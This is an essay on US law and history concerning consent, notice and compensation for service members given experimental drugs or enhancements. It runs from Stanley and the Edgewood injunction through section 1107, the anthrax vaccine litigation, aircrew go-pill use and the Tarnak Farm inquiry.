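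Stanley first sued the government for negligence and lost under *Feres*. He then brought a claim under *Bivens* (1971), in which the Supreme Court had allowed a person to seek damages from individual federal officials who violated the Constitution, even though no statute provided for it. The Court had made an exception for cases where "special factors" suggest that judges should leave the matter to Congress. In *Chappell v. Wallace* (1983) it applied that exception to enlisted personnel who sued their superior officers.

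Stanley argued that *Chappell* did not apply to him because the people he was suing were not his superiors. The lower courts let the claim proceed, but the Supreme Court rejected it by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, extended the exception to every injury incident to service because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and Congress had set up a separate system of military justice. He also thought Stanley's test would disrupt the military more than the *Feres* test, since judges would have to look into chains of command before deciding whether a case could go ahead. He considered it "irrelevant" whether Stanley had any other adequate remedy.

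During Stanley's first claim, an appeal court had found that secretly giving him LSD was part of military service. The majority in *United States v. Stanley* (1987) held that he could not reopen that point, so it did not decide the question itself. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor focused on the question in her partial dissent. She accepted that even reckless conduct in the course of service could not support a suit, but she considered this conduct "so far beyond the bounds of human decency" that it could not count as part of the military mission. She quoted the Nuremberg judges on voluntary consent and concluded that the Constitution guaranteed victims compensation from those responsible.

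Justice William Brennan also relied on Nuremberg in his dissent, the main part of which Justices Thurgood Marshall and John Paul Stevens joined. He objected that the United States had helped prosecute Nazi doctors for experimenting on people without their consent, then treated its own soldiers like laboratory animals. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported his warning that the ruling left 2.1 million service members without the Constitution's protection.

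Scalia's concern about judges examining orders is reasonable for many military disputes, but it is less persuasive here. Defense Department policy had forbidden experiments without consent since 1953, so it is hard to see how a suit over such an experiment would weaken obedience to lawful orders. O'Connor's exception would have exempted the worst cases from the bar on lawsuits without requiring courts to review ordinary commands.

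Even her exception would do little for someone injured by an enhancement. It covered only deliberate experiments done without consent, purely to gather information, and outside combat, combat training or any military emergency. Commanders normally issue stimulants or alertness devices to help with a mission or training, so a lawsuit over one would probably fail under her reasoning too.

In 1994, Congress passed a private bill that sent Stanley's claim to arbitration, and he received about $400,000 in 1996. Other test subjects could not count on Congress to do the same for them.

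### The veterans' case for notice and care

In *Stanley* the Court distinguished damages from traditional court orders that halt or prevent a violation. Veterans' groups and former test subjects sued the Defense Department, the Army, the CIA and the VA in 2009 and asked for court orders. Their two main claims relied on the Army's regulation and on a federal statute that lets courts compel an agency to take a specific action the law requires.

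The Army rewrote AR 70-25 in 1988. The new version required commanders to give volunteers any new information that might affect their well-being, even after the research had ended. It also authorized "all necessary medical care" for injury or disease that volunteers suffered because of their participation. Because of an editing mistake, the 1988 text exempted research on chemical and biological weapons. The Army corrected this "serious error" in 1990.

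The Army argued that the duty to warn covered only people who took part in experiments after 1988. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading in June 2015, partly because the Army was no longer exposing people to chemical weapons by 1988, so the rule's section on chemical weapons would have protected nobody. The judges also gave no special weight to the Army's interpretation because it had developed it during the lawsuit.

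The Army accepted that it had a duty to provide medical care but argued that the duty ended with the experiment. The majority rejected this argument because it would entitle a volunteer who fell ill during a test to treatment, but not one who fell ill the next day. They also held that the Army could not refuse care merely because some veterans could get it from the VA. Judge Clifford Wallace agreed about warnings but dissented on care, because he did not think the regulation contained a command that a court could enforce.

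The case returned to the trial court, which had already ordered the Army in 2013 to pass on new health information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Injunction Regarding the Provision of Medical Care* (2017) then set out how veterans would get treatment:

1. The Army writes to every class member whose address it has, and publicises the scheme through the media, the VA and veterans' organisations.
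2. The veteran applies with proof of participation, a diagnosis, and a doctor's short statement of why the tests caused it. If the veteran cannot afford an examination, the Army arranges a free one.
3. A panel of at least three medical professionals decides within 120 days whether the tests more likely than not caused the condition. It may allow for the age of the research, for missing records and for gaps in the science on long-term effects.
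4. If the Army's leadership approves, a military hospital treats that condition. For a veteran who lives more than 50 miles away, the Army helps to request care from the VA.
5. If the Army refuses, it must tell the veterans' lawyers, who can take the dispute back to court.

These terms deal with lost evidence better than an ordinary lawsuit would, but a veteran with no record of participation must still first persuade an Army board to correct his file. The panel's core members come from the Army's own institutes for chemical defence and infectious disease, so the court is the only outside check.

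Few veterans used the scheme. According to the *Army's Status Report Pursuant to Medical Care Injunction* (2022), the Army had received 184 applications by the end of 2021. The panel had reviewed 136 and recommended care for at least one condition in 80 of them. The Army had closed another 44 because the applicant had died or withdrawn. Even if every applicant had been in the tests of 1955 to 1975, they would make up fewer than 3 per cent of the people exposed in those years. Some of those who didn't apply were surely healthy or already receiving VA care. But the order came 42 years after the tests stopped, and many had died before they could apply.

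The veterans won because the Army had put a specific promise in writing. The promise covers only research volunteers, so it would not help a soldier who had been given the same drug to fight fatigue or had worn a headset as issued equipment. The Army could also weaken the promise for future volunteers by rewriting the regulation.

### The claims process Congress opened in 2019

In December 2019 Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to let service members or their survivors claim compensation from the Defense Department for medical malpractice. The campaign for the change centred on Richard Stayskal, an Army special forces sergeant who said that military doctors had missed his lung cancer. Feres still bars claimants from suing. The department decides the claims itself, claimants can appeal only within the department, and no court reviews the result.

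The claimant must show that a military health care provider failed to meet the professional standard of care and that this failure caused the injury. The care must have taken place in a military hospital or other qualifying medical facility, which excludes aid stations and treatment in the field. Claimants generally have two years to file after the claim arises.

The scheme would cover some enhancement injuries. If a surgeon at a military hospital carelessly placed a brain implant and caused a bleed, the patient could probably bring a claim, even if the implant was meant to improve a healthy person's performance. A pilot might also have a claim if a doctor at a base clinic prescribed dextroamphetamine despite a heart condition in the pilot's file, but the scheme would probably not cover the same prescription at a forward airfield.

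Most of the harder cases would not qualify as malpractice. If a pilot becomes dependent on a stimulant even though the doctor followed every instruction, the harm may not count as malpractice. If a headset issued as equipment injures its wearer, or an AI assistant erodes an analyst's skills, there may be no health care provider whose conduct the department could judge. In these cases Feres would still bar a negligence suit against the government, and the injured person would have to rely on military and veterans' benefits.

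## 1990 to 2004: giving unapproved drugs without consent, and the laws that followed

James Stanley and the Edgewood veterans went to court long after researchers had drugged them. In 1990 the Defense Department instead asked beforehand for permission to give troops unapproved products without their consent. The products were pyridostigmine bromide tablets, to protect against nerve agents, and a vaccine against botulism. Neither was expected to improve alertness or judgment. Their legal history and that of the anthrax vaccine, which many troops also received, matter for enhancement because they are the fullest test of a consent waiver, a legal decision that lets commanders give personnel a product without informed consent. They also produced the statute that would apply if a service wanted to issue an investigational alertness drug.

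### What the FDA had approved

Nerve agents kill by disabling acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that clears away the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Pyridostigmine binds to the same enzyme temporarily. If a soldier takes it before an attack, it shields some of the enzyme from the nerve agent long enough for two injected antidotes to work.

The main history of the Pentagon's decision is Rettig's *Military Use of Drugs Not Yet Approved by the FDA* (1999), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The Defense Department posted its chapters on GulfLINK, a website about Gulf War illnesses. The first chapter, *Introduction*, explains that the FDA approves a drug for a particular use. The agency had approved pyridostigmine in 1955 for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, and patients took several times the military dose every day for life. The drug was still investigational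 for use against nerve agents. Researchers could not ethically expose people to a lethal gas, so all the evidence that it worked for this use came from animals.

The FDA had not approved the botulinum vaccine for any use, though some workers at risk of botulism received it under a study protocol. The anthrax vaccine was licensed, and the Pentagon took the licence to cover spores that an enemy might spread through the air. It therefore sought no waiver for that vaccine, a decision that was challenged in court twelve years later.

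### The Pentagon's request

Iraq, which had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. By the end of the month, Pentagon officials were telling the FDA that they could not meet the agency's consent rules in a war. *The History of the Interim Rule*, Rettig's second chapter, available on GulfLINK, describes the talks. At one meeting, FDA officials asked who would decide if they thought a product unsuitable and the Pentagon wanted to use it anyway, but the meeting did not settle the question.

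A 1972 law also barred the Defense Department from funding experiments without consent. The department's lawyers argued that giving these products to protect troops was treatment, not research, even though the FDA classed the products as investigational.

At least one military ethics board recommended asking troops for consent before giving them the botulinum vaccine. FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999), a notice that reviewed the whole episode, cites the minutes of the 4 October 1990 meeting where an Army committee made this recommendation. A different military board then approved the vaccine's use without consent. The FDA learned of the Army committee's recommendation only after the war, and could not tell whether the second board had known about it.

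On 30 October Enrique Mendez, the Pentagon's senior health official, made the formal request. The law already excused doctors from obtaining consent when this was "not feasible". To meet that standard, the existing rule required two doctors to certify that the patient could not consent and that there was no time to reach a representative. Mendez wanted "military combat exigencies" to qualify too. He argued that a commander could not excuse a soldier from a mission for refusing a drug, and could not defensibly send the soldier into nerve gas unprotected. He added that a casualty would endanger the rest of the unit.

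The point about the unit is serious, and it applies much more to protective drugs than to most enhancements. But it is a reason for not wanting to ask for consent, and it doesn't show that asking was infeasible. The troops were conscious, and many spent months in Saudi Arabia before the fighting began.

The FDA agreed to the request and issued an interim rule on 21 December. The rule let its commissioner waive consent for one product at a time, in a specific operation involving combat or the immediate threat of it. The commissioner could do so only if an ethics review board approved, there was no satisfactory alternative, and withholding the product was against the soldiers' best interests. A waiver lasted a year at most. A week later, the Pentagon applied for waivers for pyridostigmine and the botulinum vaccine. Rettig dates both waivers to 8 January 1991, nine days before the war began,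 though the appeals court that later heard the case dated one of them to 31 December.

### Doe v. Sullivan

An anonymous serviceman in Saudi Arabia sued the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, and the defence secretary on 11 January. A district judge dismissed the case within three weeks. He considered the use of the drugs a military decision that courts should not review. He also held that using the drugs was not research, because the main purpose was "military, not scientific".

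The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Doe v. Sullivan* in July 1991, after the war had ended. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts could hear the serviceman's challenge because he was disputing a rule made by the FDA, a civilian agency, and judges routinely decide whether such agencies have stayed within the law. She then rejected the challenge, holding that the FDA had acted lawfully. Judge Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the end of the war had left nothing to decide.

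The decision gave troops a limited right to go to court. The Feres doctrine still prevented them from suing the government for damages, but they could ask a judge to check whether a civilian regulator had followed the law before their commanders relied on the regulator.

### What happened in the Gulf

More than 250,000 service members took pyridostigmine, one 30-milligram tablet every eight hours, from a pack of 21. Unit commanders decided when to start and stop. The best figures on side effects come from one Army corps that told 41,650 soldiers to take it. About half had side effects, mostly in the gut and bladder, and 483 went to an aid station or clinic. Those rates are tolerable for a drug that might prevent death from nerve gas, but a service would find them much harder to defend for a drug that only made people a little sharper.

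The FDA had granted the waiver largely because the Pentagon promised to give everyone an information sheet, but most never got one. The FDA found that, as a result, at least some soldiers took the wrong amount or ignored the order to take the tablets. The packs also lacked the "military use" label that the FDA had required, and the Pentagon did not collect reports of bad reactions promptly.

The military gave only about 8,000 doses of the botulinum vaccine because it did not have enough for everyone. Brigadier General Robert Belihar, the senior surgeon in the theatre, later testified that it made no sense to compel people to take something in such short supply, so the command made it voluntary. This undermined the claim that consent was infeasible. It also meant that the waiver no longer applied and the Pentagon had to obtain informed consent. The FDA found no signed forms, and veterans differed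 on what they had heard about the vaccine. The agency concluded that the military had not routinely obtained valid consent.

Record-keeping was even worse. Soldiers took pyridostigmine on their own, so no medic recorded the doses. Medics gave the vaccines, but some shot records listed them only as "vaccine A" or "vaccine B". Belihar said the secrecy was meant to hide battle plans, since an enemy who knew which units had been vaccinated might guess how commanders meant to use those units. In 1996 a presidential committee thought it unlikely that anyone could ever reliably establish who had received the drug or the vaccines.

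This mattered because many veterans fell ill. *White House Sets Rules for Use of Investigational Drugs* (1999), a Pentagon news story, acknowledged that a scientific literature review could not rule out pyridostigmine as a cause. Good dose records would have let researchers compare veterans who took the tablets with those who did not.

Rettig is fairly sympathetic to the officials, who had about a week between the waivers and the war, and thinks the policy was better than its execution. The lack of time is a reasonable defence of the officials but a weaker defence of the rule, because a rule for combat emergencies has to work when there is no time. A waiver takes away the soldier's right to refuse, so information and records are most of the soldier's remaining protection.

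### From the FDA to the President

The interim rule stayed in force for almost nine years. Veterans' and consumer groups asked the FDA to revoke it in 1996. The agency invited comments the next year and received 134, of which 119 were in favour of revoking the rule. The FDA drafted a proposal to do so, and the Pentagon objected. Meanwhile the Senate was considering an amendment that would have let the defence secretary request waivers with the President's agreement. According to GulfLINK, that version depended on the rule the FDA wanted to revoke. In October 1998 Congress resolved the problem by giving the decision to the President alone.

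The result is section 1107 in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Congress had passed its first version, which dealt only with notice and records, in November 1997. The present text works as follows:

- Subsections (a) to (c) require written notice before the first dose whenever the defence secretary "requests or requires" a service member to take an investigational drug or one "unapproved for its applied use". Health workers who give the drug, or who may later treat the recipients, must also learn about its side effects.
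- Subsection (d) sets out the contents of the notice: a clear statement of the drug's status, the reasons for giving it, its possible side effects and interactions, and anything else the health secretary requires.
- Subsection (e) requires an accurate entry in the member's medical record, both for the drug and for the notice.
- Subsection (f) allows only the President to waive consent, in writing, for a particular military operation. Only the defence secretary can ask for a waiver, and must send the President's decision and the reasons for the request to the leaders of the congressional defence committees.
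- Subsection (g) defines both kinds of drug. The second is any drug given for a use that its approved labelling does not describe.

The last definition, read literally, would include a go pill prescribed off-label. The Defense Department adopted the new requirements in an August 2000 directive, but in its later Instruction 6200.02 it interpreted the law more narrowly and left the status of off-label drugs for the head of the FDA to decide.

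Congress amended section 1107 in ways that matter a great deal for anyone relying on it:

| | 1997 | After 1998 | After 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of notice | Before the first dose if practicable, otherwise within 30 days | Before the first dose | Before the first dose |
| Form of notice | Written, unless the secretary found this impractical | Written | Written |
| Who may waive consent | Not covered; the FDA commissioner under the 1990 rule | The President | The President |
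| Grounds for a waiver | Not covered | Consent is not feasible, is against the member's best interests, or is not in the interests of national security | Consent is not in the interests of national security |
| Criteria the President must apply | Not covered | The FDA's, for the first two grounds only | None |

The 1998 changes clearly strengthened protection. Soldiers cannot watch for a drug's side effects if they learn about them a month after taking it, and the earlier exception for large numbers of troops and short deadlines would have covered most of what went wrong in the Gulf.

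### Did the 2004 amendment tighten the law?

Reducing the grounds for a waiver from three to one appears to make waivers harder to get. A President can no longer waive consent merely because asking for it would be impractical or because officials think a waiver is best for the soldier.

The amendment probably loosened the law in practice. The three grounds were alternatives, so a President who could cite national security never needed the other two. The 1998 text required the President to apply the FDA's criteria only to those other two, so when Congress removed them, it also removed that requirement. A President must now decide only that obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security, a phrase the section does not define.

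The change matters especially for enhancement. Under the 1990 rule, a waiver had to serve the soldier's own interests. The FDA's 1999 criteria required a substantial risk of exposure to something likely to kill or seriously injure, such as a chemical or biological weapon. An investigational stimulant for tired but otherwise safe staff would have failed both tests. Section 1107 does not now rule out such a waiver if the drug is for a particular operation and the President makes the written finding.

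The amendment lets the President waive the consent requirement only where it applies because the health secretary has determined that the drug is subject to the rules for investigational drugs. This restriction also supports the Pentagon's view that most off-label prescribing needs no waiver.

### Executive Order 13139

Most of the remaining conditions are in an order that President Clinton signed on 30 September 1999. The defence secretary must describe the threat, including how likely an enemy is to use the weapon, how it would be delivered and what it would do to someone exposed. The secretary must also file the ethics review board's minutes and voting record and certify that the request meets the FDA's criteria.

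The FDA published those criteria a few days later. Many of the 18 address a particular failure in the Gulf. For example, the Pentagon must be able to track the drug from the supplier to each recipient, and must follow up on recipients' health. The board must include at least three members from outside the federal government, to guard against the kind of second opinion that the Pentagon obtained in 1990.

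The FDA commissioner then reviews the evidence and certifies whether the request adequately addresses the criteria. The President's national security and science advisers give a joint opinion, and the President decides. If the President grants the waiver, the Pentagon's Inspector General and the FDA monitor how the department carries it out. The department must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as soon as secrecy allows. The waiver expires after a year or when the operation ends, whichever is sooner, and a renewal must meet the same tests.

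This procedure is demanding but has weaknesses. The secretary can request a waiver without meeting every criterion by explaining that full compliance would significantly impair the mission. For waivers on national security grounds, the order commits the President only to "consider" the FDA's criteria, although John Spotila, a White House budget official, testified that the President had decided to apply them (House Committee on Government Reform, *Force Protection*, 2000). The order gives soldiers no right they could enforce in court, and a later President could rewrite it.

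The order still lists all three of the 1998 grounds, but the statute overrides it, so the first two no longer have any effect. The order's standard is weakest for the third, the only ground still in effect.

Christopher Shays, who chaired the hearing, doubted the officials' assurances that waivers would be rare. He could imagine dozens of biological threats, each with an untested antidote that the Pentagon would want everyone to take. William Raub of the health department replied that the 18 conditions were "a quite formidable gauntlet". Sue Bailey, the Pentagon's health chief, said that in Bosnia her department had obtained consent for an investigational vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis instead of seeking a waiver. She added that anthrax, the most serious threat, raised no such problem because the vaccine was already licensed.

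### Doe v. Rumsfeld and the anthrax vaccine

In 1998 the Pentagon began ordering troops to take the anthrax vaccine. More than a million eventually had to take it, according to *Court ruling again stops anthrax shots for US soldiers*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The services punished or forced out some who refused.

The vaccine's 1970 licence did not specify a route of exposure. The main evidence came from a 1950s study of 1,249 workers in mills that processed goat hair. Of the 26 who developed anthrax, five had inhaled it. None of the five had been vaccinated, which is encouraging, but an expert panel advising the FDA thought there were too few cases to judge protection against inhaled anthrax. In 1996 the manufacturer applied to study the vaccine as an investigational product so that it could add inhaled anthrax to the label. The next year the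 Pentagon asked the FDA whether the existing licence covered inhaled anthrax, and a senior FDA official replied that this reading was "not inconsistent with the current label".

Six service members and civilian contract employees sued in March 2003 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003), Judge Emmet Sullivan was not persuaded by the official's statement. He found that the FDA had never formally decided the question, that the manufacturer's application was still open, and that the vaccine was therefore investigational for this use. Giving it without consent or a presidential waiver violated section 1107.

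Two parts of the judge's reasoning are useful beyond vaccines. He agreed to hear the case because the plaintiffs were challenging a headquarters policy, not a battlefield order. He also treated the loss of consent as an injury in itself, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the vaccine was dangerous. The government reported 105 serious reactions among more than 830,000 recipients.

Eight days later the FDA issued a final rule declaring the vaccine safe and effective against every form of anthrax, based on a classification it had proposed eighteen years earlier. The judge then lifted his order for everyone except the six plaintiffs. But in October 2004, in *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2004) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he struck down the new rule because the FDA had not followed the required procedure, and barred compulsory vaccination throughout the armed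 forces. Congress's amendment to section 1107 became law the next day, too soon to have been a response to the ruling.

The FDA repeated the process and reached the same conclusion in December 2005. The ban then lapsed under the terms of the judge's order, as the D.C. Circuit (2006) confirmed. The Pentagon made the vaccine compulsory again, and a further challenge failed. The appeals court deferred to the FDA's scientific judgement, according to FindLaw's *Rempfer v. Sharfstein* (2009).

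The case showed that section 1107 can stop a programme run by the Pentagon's leadership, but the protection lasted only until the regulator completed its paperwork. It also came too late for many who had refused the vaccine, and LSU Law Center's *Military Anthrax Vaccine Cases* lists several decisions that upheld their punishment. A soldier who thinks a product is investigational has to either obey and sue, or refuse and risk a court martial.

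### Emergency use and the COVID-19 mandate

While the first anthrax case was under way, Congress created a separate process that lets the health secretary authorise emergency use of unapproved products, usually on condition that recipients are told they may refuse them. Section 1107a of the U.S. Code, added in November 2003, lets the President waive that condition for troops. Since 2004 the President has been able to do so only on grounds of national security, as under section 1107.

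The safeguards are weaker here. If the President waives the option to refuse and time is short, the Pentagon can wait up to 30 days after giving recipients the product to tell them about it, a delay that Congress had removed from section 1107 in 1998. When the authorisation rests on the defence secretary's finding of a military emergency, subsections (a) to (f) of section 1107 do not apply. The Pentagon must still make an entry in the recipient's medical record.

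The Pentagon turned to an emergency authorisation after it lost in court in 2004. In April 2005 the judge allowed it to offer the anthrax vaccine under that authorisation, but only to volunteers.

Both precedents shaped the military's COVID-19 vaccination policy. While the first vaccines had only emergency authorisation, the forces offered them to volunteers, because making them compulsory would have required a presidential waiver, which President Biden did not issue. On 24 August 2021, the day after the FDA fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered all service members to be vaccinated with fully licensed products. Some sued, arguing that the doses on offer still carried emergency-use labels, so the dispute was again about a product's regulatory status. Austin withdrew the mandate in January 2023, after Congress required him to.

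### Has any President waived consent?

There appears to be no public record of a presidential waiver under either section. The 1999 order lets the government delay publication for secrecy, so the lack of a notice is not conclusive. But the Pentagon had strong reasons to seek a waiver in the anthrax case, where the judge had pointed out that one would quickly end the dispute, and it chose other options.

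Shays was therefore probably wrong to expect frequent requests. Moving the decision to the President seems to have made waivers politically risky. It has also given the Pentagon a strong reason to get products approved, since commanders can order troops to take an approved product without a presidential waiver. In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the FDA approved pyridostigmine for use against the nerve agent soman, based on animal evidence. Approval brings better evidence and oversight than a waiver, but soldiers still have no choice about taking the product.

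### Devices and software

Section 1107 covers drugs, and the courts have applied it to vaccines, but it does not cover devices. Devices had already come up in 1990, when the Pentagon's list of products for the Gulf that still needed FDA clearance included an oxygen generator and an anaesthesia machine. The emergency-use section refers to a "product", which can be a device, but the emergency has to involve something like a chemical or biological attack, so a headset that keeps a drone operator alert on a night shift would not qualify.

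The omission may even help the wearer of a brain-computer interface that the FDA regulates as an investigational medical device. Under a 1987 agreement with the FDA, the Pentagon follows the agency's consent rules when it tests such devices, and section 1107 does not authorize the President to waive them.

Service members have much weaker legal protection if a unit issues a headset as ordinary equipment, or if the maker sells it as a non-medical product. Courts heard the serviceman's case in 1991 and the plaintiffs' case in 2003 because a civilian agency had to classify what their commanders wanted to give them. There is no such classification to challenge for an attention monitor outside the FDA's rules or an AI assistant that filters an analyst's reports. Section 1107 gives a soldier ordered to take an investigational drug the right to a written explanation before the first dose and an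 entry in the medical file, but it gives neither right to a soldier ordered to wear such a headset.

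## Stimulants for aircrew, from Vietnam to the present instructions

The US Air Force did not need a consent waiver for dextroamphetamine, the "go pill", because it was an approved drug that military doctors prescribed off-label. By the early 2000s, each pilot signed a form agreeing to take it. On paper, this arrangement was much better than the one for pyridostigmine in the Gulf. Its weakness was that the commanders who authorised the pill also decided who flew, and two pilots facing manslaughter charges in 2003 cited this in their defence.

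### From Vietnam to the Gulf War

Strategic Air Command, which flew the Air Force's long-range bombers, approved limited use of amphetamine in 1960. Tactical Air Command, which flew fighters, followed in 1962. Hardly any written records describe amphetamine use in Vietnam, so *Stimulant Use in Extended Flight Operations* (Cornum, Caldwell and Cornum, 1997) relied on interviews with pilots. One who had flown Army helicopter gunships recalled that some kind of "upper" was available like candy, with essentially no control over the dose.

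Paco Geisler took amphetamine as a fighter pilot in Vietnam and again as a squadron commander during the 1989 invasion of Panama. In Vietnam it made him nervous and "wired", but in Panama he just felt wide awake. Cornum and colleagues attribute the difference to the small, medically supervised doses used in 1989. That is plausible, though Geisler was also much older by then and the invasion was short.

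Between wars, fighter pilots took the pills mainly on ocean crossings. Some refused them, saying they didn't need them. On one crossing to Germany, a formation diverted to England because some of its pilots could not stay awake.

By the 1991 Gulf War, Air Force doctors were also issuing no-go pills, sedatives that help aircrew sleep between missions, usually temazepam (Restoril). The Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's guide describes how one F-15 squadron used both drugs. The flight surgeon gave pilots four to six Dexedrine tablets at a time, replaced them as needed and recorded the amounts in a logbook. He recommended one or two tablets every four hours, but most pilots took one every two or three hours.

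The squadron's commander required every pilot to carry the tablets on every flight but let each pilot decide whether to take them. He took none himself after reaching the Gulf. The flight surgeon thought a number of pilots were using more than they needed, but he stopped worrying when their use ended with the heavy flying.

### The Desert Storm survey

In May 1991 Tactical Air Command sent an anonymous survey to the fighter squadrons that had fought in Operation Desert Storm, the air and ground war against Iraq. About 43 per cent of the pilots (464) replied. GulfLINK's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications* (1996), the Air Force's tally, reports that 65 per cent of these pilots had taken go pills while deploying to the region and 57 per cent had taken them at some point in the war. Use ranged from 3 to 96 per cent across units and was higher in those that flew long air patrols.

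Newspapers later misread some of these figures. The Virginian-Pilot's *Navy to Tighten Control of Pills* (2003) reported that 58 per cent of the pilots took stimulants occasionally and 17 per cent regularly, but in the tally those are percentages of the pilots who used stimulants, not of everyone who replied. Regular users made up about 10 per cent of the respondents, or some 45 pilots.

*The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations* (1995), the published paper on the survey, reports that 58 to 61 per cent of users considered the drug "beneficial or essential" to operations. It concludes that 5 milligrams every four hours worked without major side effects. In the internal tally, 61 per cent of users called the pills essential. That is a much stronger endorsement, so it matters which wording the pilots saw.

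More than half the pilots did not reply, so the true share who took the pills during the war could have been anywhere from about 25 per cent, if none of the non-respondents used them, to about 82 per cent, if all of them did. The survey went out two months after the Air Force had banned the pills, so pilots who wanted them back had a reason to answer and to praise them.

The tally records no reports of adverse side effects, but it lists four suspected cases: one of nausea, two of jitteriness and one of spatial disorientation while flying in cloud. Spatial disorientation can be fatal because a pilot can lose track of which way is up. A single case can't show that the drug was responsible, and a pilot in the F-15 squadron believed that amphetamine had reduced his disorientation.

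The survey is probably more reliable on working conditions. Duty days ran past 14 hours for 38 per cent of respondents, and 23 per cent had less than six hours off between duties. According to the Navy guide, people need at least four or five hours of sleep a day to keep performing. After eating, washing and planning the next flight, many of these pilots must have been close to that minimum, so the pills were partly making up for the schedule.

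Only 269 pilots answered the questions on sedatives, and 54 per cent of them had taken one. The most common reasons were noise and trouble getting "unwired" after a mission. Either combat or the go pill could have caused that trouble, and the survey could not distinguish between them.

### The ban and the return

In March 1991, just after the fighting ended, the Air Force's chief of staff stopped all use of in-flight medication. Bonné, who reported on the programme for MSNBC in 2003, dates the suspension to 1992 and reports the Air Force's explanation that missions had returned to normal. Cornum and colleagues suspected other motives. They thought policymakers knew little about low doses and feared both addiction and commanders using the drug to get "superhuman effort" out of tired crews. They also mention discomfort with chemical enhancement and fear of the press.

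They argued for lifting the ban mainly on safety grounds. Fatigue had contributed to several of the most serious accidents in the Gulf, and none of the pilots involved was using amphetamine. They admitted that this could not prove the drug made flying safer. They also accepted that commanders had abused stimulants in the Second World War and possibly in Vietnam, but trusted that strict rules and better training would prevent a repeat.

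They also suggested that the Air Force might classify its use of the drug to keep it out of the media. Secrecy would have undone much of the good of their other proposals, because outsiders couldn't have checked whether commanders were following strict rules.

Bonné reports that the pills returned in 1996 as flights over the Balkans grew longer and crews began to complain. Yet Cornum and colleagues were still asking the Air Force to lift the ban in the spring of 1997. They may have written the article before the pills returned, or the Air Force may have allowed them only for some units at first.

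### What the trials found

Caldwell, who wrote the 1997 article with two others, had also run the simulator trials that provided its best evidence. One trial tested six male helicopter pilots and another tested six female pilots. Each pilot went without a night's sleep twice, once on dextroamphetamine and once on a placebo, and each time flew a simulator between 1 a.m. and 5 p.m. A pilot who had woken at 7 the previous morning would have been awake for 34 hours by the end.

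On the placebo, the pilots' control of the aircraft got progressively worse, especially between 3 and 10 a.m., and was still below normal in the afternoon. On dextroamphetamine, it stayed at its rested level all day. Comparing each pilot's performance on the drug and on the placebo can give a clear answer from a few people, but twelve pilots are far too few to reveal an uncommon bad reaction.

Caldwell's group later tested modafinil, which US regulators approved in 1998 for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. Modafinil mainly blocks the dopamine transporter rather than reversing it as amphetamine does, and doctors consider it less prone to abuse. In a trial published in 2000, six helicopter pilots stayed awake for 40 hours and took three doses of 200 milligrams. They flew four of six manoeuvres better than on placebo, but some felt sick or dizzy. In a study the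 group reported in 2004, ten pilots of F-117 attack aircraft stayed awake for 37 hours. Three doses of 100 milligrams greatly reduced the decline in their flying but did not fully prevent it.

Evidence from combat is harder to interpret. *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* (2004) examined 94 bomber sorties by 75 pilots during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The flights averaged about 17 hours from one airfield and 35 from another. The pilots chose whether to take the drug, drink coffee or sleep on board, so the ones who took it may have been the most tired. Such records show how crews used the drug in combat, but not how much it helped them.

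All of these trials and missions concern fatigue, not cognitive enhancement. Cornum and colleagues also summarise experiments from the 1940s and 1950s in which amphetamine improved the performance of rested volunteers by about 5 per cent on most mental tasks, with the largest gains in reaction time and hand-eye coordination. They report that no experiment found a decline. This is hard to reconcile with the wartime warnings about men on Benzedrine who felt excellent and made mistakes, although tests of reaction time would not necessarily detect bad judgement.

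The US Army has registered a study of stimulants in rested soldiers (NCT03893032) that would test enhancement directly, but the Army does not appear to have published results. For now, the case for giving these drugs to rested personnel depends on a small average gain in old laboratory tests.

### Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, two F-16 fighters of the Illinois Air National Guard were flying home from a long patrol over Afghanistan. Major William Umbach led, with Major Harry Schmidt as his wingman. Near Kandahar, Canadian soldiers were training at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp that coalition troops used as a firing range. They began firing at 21:16 GMT, according to the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Visual Timeline Chart*, and about five minutes later Schmidt reported fire on the ground.

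The pilots took it for anti-aircraft fire. According to *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002), the controllers, aboard an AWACS radar aircraft, let Umbach try to locate the source of the firing. Schmidt asked to attack it with his cannon. The controllers told him to stand by, then asked for more information and told him to hold fire. Schmidt gave them the information, declared self-defence and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

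An American and a Canadian general jointly led the coalition's investigation. Their board found that the two pilots had failed to exercise flight discipline, broken the rules of engagement and used lethal force inappropriately. It also found that failings in the pilots' immediate command had contributed.

A separate Canadian inquiry also put the main blame on the pilots and none on the soldiers (Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry, *Final Report*, 2002). In its *Detailed Findings*, the board found that the squadron's planners had filtered out airspace information that might have prevented the attack. Neither the pilots nor the AWACS crew knew about the range. Schmidt seems to have seen an enemy gun partly because he expected one. He also failed to mark the target properly, so he could not send coordinates that might have identified it as the range.

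The investigators looked into the go pills. A news report reposted on the forum site Canadaka quotes the Canadian findings. Both men's blood and urine tests were normal, except that one pilot's drug screen was weakly positive, which matched what he had said about taking go pills. Both had passed their ground tests without side effects. The coalition board's medical adviser concluded that the pills had "no adverse effect" on the pilots.

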